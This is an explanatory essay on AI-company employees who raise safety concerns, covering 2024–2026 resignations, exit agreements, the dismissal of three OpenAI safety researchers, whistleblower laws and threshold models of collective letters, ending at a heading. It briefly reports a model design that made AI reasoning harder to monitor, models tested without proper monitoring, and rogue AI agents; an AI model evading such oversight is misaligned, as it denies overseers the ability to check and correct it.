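When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly to publish more freely than the company allowed and to be, and appear, less biased.

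Brundage's job had been to raise problems of readiness inside OpenAI, so his exit didn't follow from silence. He had disagreed with the company about how much he could publish, but he did not accuse it of ignoring a particular warning. OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave and expected to learn from his work. It also offered to help with it, for example by giving him early access to its models.

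In March 2025, months after leaving OpenAI on friendly terms, Brundage accused the company of rewriting the history of how cautiously it had released an earlier model, GPT-2. An analyst who reads only farewell messages can miss such later criticism. Brundage then founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. People are more likely to support these audits if they distrust developers, so he has an interest in criticizing them. That is no reason to dismiss his argument for audits, which others can check.

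### Two resignations in February 2026

In the resignation letter quoted earlier, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic also wrote that "the world is in peril." Gizmodo pointed out that the only perils he named were AI and bioweapons, and that he attributed the rest to "a whole series of interconnected crises." A footnote in the letter referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism," a term from its subtitle.

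Sharma wrote in his letter that he was proud of his efforts to help Anthropic live up to its values through more internal transparency, which suggests that he had tried to improve the company before leaving. But he didn't say which proposals it had accepted or refused. Anthropic thanked him for his research and noted that he had not been its head of safety. This fairly corrected some headlines, but the letter contained little for the company to answer.

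Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she worried that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to use this information to manipulate them. She did not object to all advertising, and she proposed alternatives, including independent oversight of how the company used the data.

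OpenAI had already promised to label the ads, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but thought the company would later have strong financial reasons to break them. Outsiders can check this prediction over time, unlike a warning that the world is in peril.

Hitzig wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI anticipate the problems it would create, but had gradually concluded that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her situation resembles resigned silence in that she no longer expected speaking up inside the company to achieve anything, but she responded by leaving and speaking in public. She didn't describe a meeting at which she had objected to the ads, so it is hard to say how much she had raised concerns internally before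 leaving.

### Coxon's warning about both companies

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His own job had been to make AI more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data.

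The next day, he gave Mills (2026) more details in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead it to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

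Mills's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon did not disclose any wrongdoing by Anthropic. He objected to the whole industry's strategy, which may explain why he didn't mention an internal complaint that the company had rejected. An employee can report a broken test to her manager, but no manager can end a race between several companies. Executives might try, but four months is little time to persuade them.

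Coxon also gave up money when he left Anthropic. He told Mills that employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months short of that. Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. He also had money to lose by criticizing OpenAI, because he still held shares in that company.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published. Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The posts may have influenced him, but he gave other reasons in his essay, and employees of several developers had already raised the idea in July.

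Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, set out to explain why Coxon's resignation drew much more attention than earlier ones with similar warnings. One likely reason is that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what he had written, so the company couldn't easily dismiss him as a newcomer who had misunderstood it. His exit also gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak, so in this case exit and voice strengthened each other.

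The posts also reached politicians. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Some observers doubted Coxon's claims. The investor Azeem Azhar proposed testing whether Anthropic believed them by checking if it listed the risk in the documents for its coming share sale. A company can mislead the public about danger with few consequences, but investors can sue if it misleads them.

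### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's launch safety reports, left the company after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough," and a week later told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken," according to *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

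An OpenAI safety leader who quit wanted to borrow redundancy from nuclear power and aviation, so that one human error can't cause a disaster, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI, and thought new rules and laws would not be enough.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. In the weeks before the essay, it had canceled a model after safety tests, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue AI agents. These steps are some evidence for its claim, but Robinson's criticism can still be right, because a company that stops after something has gone wrong may still be working by the trial and error he objected to. He wanted safeguards that would work before the first failure.

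The News International doesn't mention executives rejecting a particular warning from Robinson. His complaint that everyone was too busy sprinting from launch to launch suggests a different problem, in which people are free to object but have no time to work out what they would propose.

### The departures nobody hears about

Of the people who left in 2026, only Hitzig tied her resignation to one specific decision. The others objected to a culture, a competitive race or a conflict of values, so their statements are better evidence of why committed people lose faith in a developer than of what happens when an employee reports a fault.

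Public resignations also can't show how many people leave over safety. Suppose two companies each lose 100 employees in a year, 40 of them over safety concerns at the first company and 3 at the second. If two people from each company publish their reasons, the companies look the same from outside. Some who leave may keep quiet because they want to work in the industry again. Others have signed away the right to criticize their former employer, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to do when he left OpenAI in 2024.

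People who are content with their company rarely publish essays about it, and if they do, readers may suspect them of protecting their shares. Those who leave can also have interests at stake, such as a book, a new company or the attention that a dramatic warning brings. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and presumably owned their shares, so leaving cost them less than it cost Coxon. A wealthy researcher has less to lose financially by being frank. Her frankness helps the public learn what insiders think, but it is a poor guide to what a junior engineer would dare to say.

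An outside body could fill some of these gaps by asking everyone who leaves a developer the survey questions suggested earlier and publishing only the totals. The totals would then include the 40 people in the example, even if none of them wanted to be named.

### Should worried employees leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His call goes against the reasoning of the many safety researchers who joined these companies because they thought they could do more good inside.

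An employee who leaves stops helping her company race to develop AI, and she can speak without its permission. Her departure may also give the colleagues who stay more influence, because managers now know that people will quit. But if the company soon replaces her with someone equally skilled and less worried, it loses little speed and some of its caution. The effect of her leaving depends heavily on her work. If she makes models more capable, the company loses that help, but if she tests them for danger, her departure may weaken its safeguards.

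Employees who stay can see confidential results and object before a launch. Researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and OpenAI shelved it. Outsiders could not have raised these concerns because they had no access to the model.

The choice between staying and resigning depends partly on how long an insider's influence lasts. Suppose a safety researcher has a 5 percent chance of preventing a serious mistake at each of eight launches in a year. Her chance of preventing at least one is about 34 percent. If resigning in public would have a 20 percent chance of achieving something equally valuable, she should stay. But if she becomes a tolerated dissenter like Ball, and each argument she loses halves her chance of winning the next, her chance for the year falls to about 10 percent, and she would do better to resign.

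She can't observe these chances, and as Hirschman warned, she may find a stronger reason to stay each time things get worse. To guard against this, she can decide in advance what would make her leave and tell a colleague she trusts. The engineer with the suspicious transcripts might decide to leave if, at a launch, executives publish a test score they know is unreliable. She should report the fault before she considers resigning, because if she leaves without mentioning it, perhaps nobody else will reread the transcripts.

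Hirschman argued that an organization recovers best when some people leave quickly enough to alarm its managers and others stay long enough to give the managers time to fix the problem. People can also leave and come back with more power. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and returned in 2026 as a member of its foundation's board and safety committee, which can delay a model's release.

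## Dismissals, exit agreements and legal protection

Companies can discourage criticism from former as well as current employees. One way is a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person, often a departing employee, promises not to criticize the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI tied this promise to equity that its employees had already earned.

### The price of criticizing OpenAI

Employees normally keep their vested equity, the part they have worked long enough to own, whatever they later say about the company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing it, or even saying that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff could sell equity, and because the company was privately held, they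 would have had few other ways to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. The New York Times put the equity he risked losing at about $1.7 million, which Kokotajlo said was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI these powers. His signature doesn't prove that he had noticed the clause, since executives sign many long documents, but he was responsible for it either way. Within days, OpenAI dropped the promise from its exit papers and released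 former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the people deciding whether to sign couldn't have known that it wouldn't. The lack of criticism from people who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content. Because the agreement was secret, journalists couldn't find out which of them were free to answer.

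In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about other OpenAI agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing certain information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

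Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to a LessWrong user who had raised the matter, writing on the site that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose that they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity, so its former employees had less to lose than OpenAI's. The company said it would not enforce the old terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October 2024, it added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

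A contract can also make it harder to leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had agreed not to work for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, often while still on full pay. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. These terms don't forbid criticism, but they weaken an employee's threat to leave for a rival. According to Hirschman, the threat of leaving makes managers listen.

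### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman.

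Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. According to him, when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had earlier been warned for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a reason he was dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

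In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode," which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues that she worried about harm to users and doubted that the company could keep such content away from teenagers. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false." The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

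### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The dismissals of October 2026 are better documented. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. During the investigation, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

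OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The September article said the design improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team called the three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages.

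On October 1, OpenAI said that its investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The researchers deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak said the company told him, without details and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
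- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning visible. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

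On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak," and that if people could suddenly lose their jobs for normal conduct, everyone was "left guessing where the line is." They also denied being the source of the September article, which they said had damaged their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

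OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the three recommendations.

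The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. According to an October 2 Straits Times report, OpenAI said the violations included work involving an outside evaluation organization, which fits what Korbak said he was told. OpenAI also accepted the recommendation to clarify how staff may work with outsiders, while insisting that the three had violated "clear policies." These positions are compatible if the company's rules on confidential information were clear but its rules on collaboration were not. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it proceeded.

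Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by November 13.

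Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, protection from dismissal would not have helped, because the employees had already warned people who could act, and those executives put the schedule first.

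### Why outsiders can't tell what the motive was

OpenAI has not published the evidence against the three researchers, and it may have good reasons, such as employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the information. The researchers can't prove their messages were harmless by publishing them, because the company could call that another disclosure. Disappearing messages may also have erased evidence that would have supported either side. Many people use them for privacy, but someone hiding a leak would use them too.

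Wang's account should be easier to check, because a request to IT and a message to the executive would normally leave records that OpenAI or an independent investigator could compare with what she says. Those records would show whether she was telling the truth about the email, but not why OpenAI considered it serious enough to dismiss her.

A dismissed employee's history of objections does not by itself show retaliation. Raising problems is part of a safety employee's job, so we should expect some dismissed employees to have objected even at a company that never retaliates. Suppose 60 percent of a company's safety staff objected to something important in the past year, and the company dismisses five safety employees for unrelated reasons. On average, three of the five will have objected.

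A fairer test would compare people who broke the same rule. Suppose that over several years a company caught 10 public critics and 20 other employees sharing information improperly, then dismissed 3 of the critics and 1 of the others. The critics would have been six times as likely to lose their jobs (30 percent compared with 5 percent). But they might have been dismissed more often because they shared more sensitive material, so someone would have to read the files to check. A court or regulator can demand those files, but journalists and former colleagues usually can't.

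A company may also have more than one motive for a dismissal. Managers might punish a breach by someone who had made their work difficult but overlook the same breach by someone they like. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete. OpenAI also had reasons other than criticism to be strict about secrets. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

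### How a dismissal can deter others whatever its motive

Colleagues can't determine the motive either, but they still have to decide what to do. Suppose the engineer with the suspicious transcripts used to see a 4 percent chance that the company would punish her for speaking up. With the earlier values, her expected gain from speaking was 5 points and her expected loss was 4% × 80 = 3.2 points, so she would have spoken.

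Then the company dismisses three colleagues who worked on safety. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is telling the truth about why, in which case her own risk is still 4 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it was punishing criticism, in which case her risk is 15 percent. Her overall estimate rises to 7.3 percent and her expected loss to 5.8 points, so she now stays silent, even though she thinks the company is probably being honest.

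Dismissals can discourage more kinds of speech when the rules are unclear. If an employee knows that the company dismissed her colleagues for sending a particular document to an outsider, she can avoid doing that and still object at a launch review. If she knows only that they "mishandled sensitive information," she may also stop asking METR technical questions, writing down her doubts, or discussing test results with another team. Even a company that has done nothing wrong therefore has good reason to explain which conduct it punished.

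A company can't ignore serious leaks just because dismissing someone might frighten others. If it couldn't trust its staff with secrets, it might show them fewer test results and admit fewer outside evaluators, and safety would suffer. But it could ask an independent person to review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a safety concern. It could then tell staff whether the reviewer agreed with the decision, without publishing the confidential details.

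No published survey has measured whether OpenAI's staff became more reluctant to speak after October 1. The main evidence comes from the three researchers, who have a dispute with the company and rely on what former colleagues tell them. Their fear of a chilling effect is plausible, but we don't know how large the effect is.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy lets employees report through managers, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation against people who report in good faith. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that only OpenAI, out of seven companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

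Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting possible violations of its safety framework. Google's code of conduct, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff, prohibits retaliation and ends with an instruction to "speak up" if employees see something they think isn't right. A general code like Google's covers many kinds of misconduct, but it is less helpful to an engineer unsure whether to report forty aborted test runs.

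In December 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI published an assessment of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company had a strong speak-up culture. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Such ratings are useful for comparing companies' commitments, but they don't measure what happens to an employee who objects. A company whose staff speak freely can get a low rating because its framework says little about speaking up, and a company could raise its rating by writing better promises.

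Written policies also help only if people know about them, and many respondents to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey did not know about theirs.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. This works fairly well in industries with detailed safety rules, such as nuclear power, where a dangerous practice is usually also a violation. Advanced AI has far fewer rules, so a company can release a model after careless testing, or race a rival toward AI that improves itself, without necessarily breaking any law. Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic and OpenAI concerned mostly legal conduct, as did Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertisements in ChatGPT.

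Some newer laws also cover dangers that may be legal:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government, or inside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for managing the most serious AI risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company |
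| New York's general law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including former staff and contractors | Violations of EU law, including its AI Act | Inside the company, authorities, and sometimes the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | AI-related violations, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Government, Congress, or inside the company |

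California law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least every three months. The monthly updates may reduce resigned silence, since employees can see that someone is looking into their concern.

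Critics object that SB 53 covers too few people. Its special protection applies only to employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. A safety tester like the engineer would probably qualify, but Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, probably wouldn't have. This is a serious gap because someone who trains a model may be the first to notice it behaving strangely. The case for a narrow law is that people who don't work on risk may misunderstand what they see, and that companies need to control who discloses confidential information. But an employee outside the group could still report to her manager or the attorney general, and neither would have to make the information public.

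SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The engineer's test measured whether the model would help a user carry out an attack, so her concern might not count even if she could prove it. And because she has only a suspicion about the test software, a court might doubt that she had reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger. The law could leave unprotected the early, uncertain warnings that people already find hardest to give.

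She would be in a stronger position if executives published the score after learning that it was unreliable. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As laws impose more such duties, more of the conduct that is dangerous becomes illegal, and ordinary whistleblower protection covers employees who report it.

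New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who learns that her company has hidden an incident could then report that as a violation of law. New York's general whistleblower law already goes further than California's because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Under that law, an employee must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body.

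The EU directive, by contrast, covers only reports about breaches of EU law, but it protects more kinds of people and gives them more ways to report. It has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, her employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. Google DeepMind's staff in London fall under British law instead, which can protect reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the conduct causing the danger is legal.

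Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people nationwide, including contractors, who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and double back pay, and a company couldn't make them waive these rights in a contract. The bill would fill much of the gap in legal protection, but someone with only a hunch would still have to decide whether the danger was specific enough.

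None of these protections would clearly have covered the dismissed OpenAI researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, explained in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects disclosures to the government or inside a company, but not to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge whether the dismissals were right without knowing what the three researchers had shared.

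Bullock's caution is reasonable, since a law that protected any disclosure to any nonprofit would let employees give away trade secrets or dangerous technical details. But outside evaluators may understand a technical warning better than a government office would. As a compromise, the law could name a few evaluators with strict security rules and protect employees who report serious dangers to them.

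Even an employee the law covers has to prove her case. In California, she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the only reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A lawsuit can take years, and winning may not restore her reputation or her place on the team.

### Whether reporting systems work

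The best evidence on internal channels comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for more than a thousand US companies. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more went on to face fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less to settle them.

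In an earlier summary for Harvard Business Review, Stubben and Welch estimated that a company with report volume one standard deviation higher had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. The effect on the number of lawsuits is modest, but it contradicts the common assumption that many complaints mean a company is badly run. It also fits Edmondson's finding that better-run hospital units reported more errors.

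The study can't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies with honest managers may receive more reports and also break fewer laws. The reports mostly concerned ordinary problems such as harassment, theft and accounting, which lawyers and personnel departments know how to investigate. Investigating a report that a safety test may be faulty takes someone who can read the transcripts, and a mistake might never lead to a lawsuit. An AI developer could still learn from its own hotline by counting the reports that led it to find a real fault, change a test or delay a launch.

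*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the identifiable employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 percent said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These are whistleblowers' own accounts, and they come from major scandals, so the figure doesn't predict what will happen to an engineer who questions a test at a review. It does suggest that whistleblowers can suffer severe consequences at work even when the problem is serious enough to become public.

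Dyck and colleagues also found evidence that financial rewards may encourage employees to report fraud. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered, and such cases are especially common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Other differences between industries could explain part of the gap. A similar reward would be hard to design for AI safety, because preventing a disaster recovers no money from which to pay the employee, and a large payment might encourage weak or exaggerated warnings.

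## Collective letters by technology employees

Whistleblower laws protect employees one at a time, but employees can also protect each other by signing the same letter. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss at most five critics, because losing more would disrupt its work. If ten people sign a letter and the company picks five of them at random, each signer has a 50 percent chance of losing her job. If a thousand sign, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. A real company wouldn't pick at random, so the organizers take a larger risk than the people who sign last.

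Signers also learn how many colleagues agree with them. An engineer who kept quiet at a review because nobody else seemed worried might think again if she saw forty colleagues' names under a letter about unreliable tests. But one more name adds little to a long list, so she may leave the signing to others.

### How one person can change the count from 100 to 1

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why the number of people who join a collective action can be a poor guide to what they think. A person joins once the number of others acting reaches her threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, voting and the spread of new technology.

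Suppose 100 employees can sign a letter, and everyone can see how many have signed so far. Each employee has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before they sign. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

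If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first employee still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter ends up with one name. A journalist would probably describe the first workforce as united and the second as content except for one employee, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

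In general, if *r* is the share of people who have signed and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, people keep signing until *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also considered a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, only about 4 people sign. If it is 13, nearly everyone does, because slightly more people have very low thresholds and their signatures lead the rest to sign.

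The launch review could work the same way. If nine of the twelve people there doubt the test, but each will speak up only after someone else has, nobody will speak. If one of the nine becomes willing to go first, the other eight will follow.

An organizer can get around this by privately asking people how many others would have to sign before they would. In the second workforce, each person would sign if the other 99 did, so the organizer could publish all 100 names at once. But people would have to trust her with their answers.

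Granovetter didn't try to explain where thresholds come from, but he did expect teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. An engineer who doesn't yet own her shares might likewise wait for more signatures than a colleague who does. In the simple model, every signature also counts equally, but an employee may care more about one name from her own team than fifty from another office.

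### Public opinions that differ from private ones

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how social pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold, which he calls preference falsification. This goes further than silence. An engineer who has doubts but says "looks fine to me" at a review is misstating her opinion, not just withholding it.

Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people who disliked their communist governments had pretended to support them, so each of them overestimated how loyal the others were. As protests grew, being honest became safer, and people joined quickly. Some sincere supporters of the old governments then had a reason to pretend they had always opposed them.

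The number of signatures on a letter therefore understates how many people agree with it if signing is dangerous, and overstates it if refusing to sign is dangerous. OpenAI's staff signed two very different letters within seven months, and the signatures may have understated agreement with one and overstated agreement with the other.

### Why nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed for Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter demanding his return, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company," and they threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

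Employees had a lot of money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman and reported its understanding that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* adds that private trading in OpenAI's shares, at prices that implied an even higher value, dried up after the dismissal. One former employee who had signed later said that people had millions of dollars at stake and talked about what the crisis meant for the sale. Few seem to have wanted to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarizes reporting by Business Insider, describes the threat to leave as partly a bluff.

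There is also some evidence of social pressure. The Washington Post reported that employees described "intense peer pressure" to sign, according to *Comment on OpenAI leaders warned of abusive behavior before Sam Altman's ouster*, an online discussion of the Post's article. The discussion also quotes a passage about people who texted each other between 2 and 2:30 a.m., begging colleagues who could edit the document to add their names. The texts suggest eagerness to sign, but that eagerness may have come from fear of being left off the list.

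Refusing to sign became more conspicuous as the list grew. An employee who had not signed was one of 693 when the letter had 77 signatures, but one of 23 when it had 747. If Altman returned, he would be able to see who was missing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following April, did not sign, and said that there had been pressure to do so. Refusing did not necessarily indicate support for the old board. Aschenbrenner agreed that it should resign, but objected that the letter didn't call for the new board to be independent.

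Many employees may also have signed because they wanted the company to survive. The board had removed a popular chief executive with very little explanation, and investors and senior colleagues were warning of collapse. Fortune (2024) reports that Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said employees believed Altman's return was the "right thing." Altman cited the letter as a sign of his team's commitment to the mission. When critics later suggested that employees had acted purely for money, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim.

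The former employee who spoke about the money disputed this, but said that many colleagues signed without really trusting Altman because they thought the company would collapse otherwise. Saving the company would also protect the value of their shares, so the signers themselves may not know which reason mattered more.

Conformity probably added some names but is unlikely to explain most of them. Refusing wouldn't have made the first few hundred signers stand out, because most of their colleagues hadn't signed yet, although some may have felt pressure from their managers. The early signatures are therefore better evidence of sincere support than the last hundred. Neither group's signatures show that OpenAI's staff would have been equally willing to sign a letter criticizing Altman.

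### Thirteen signers for "A Right to Warn"

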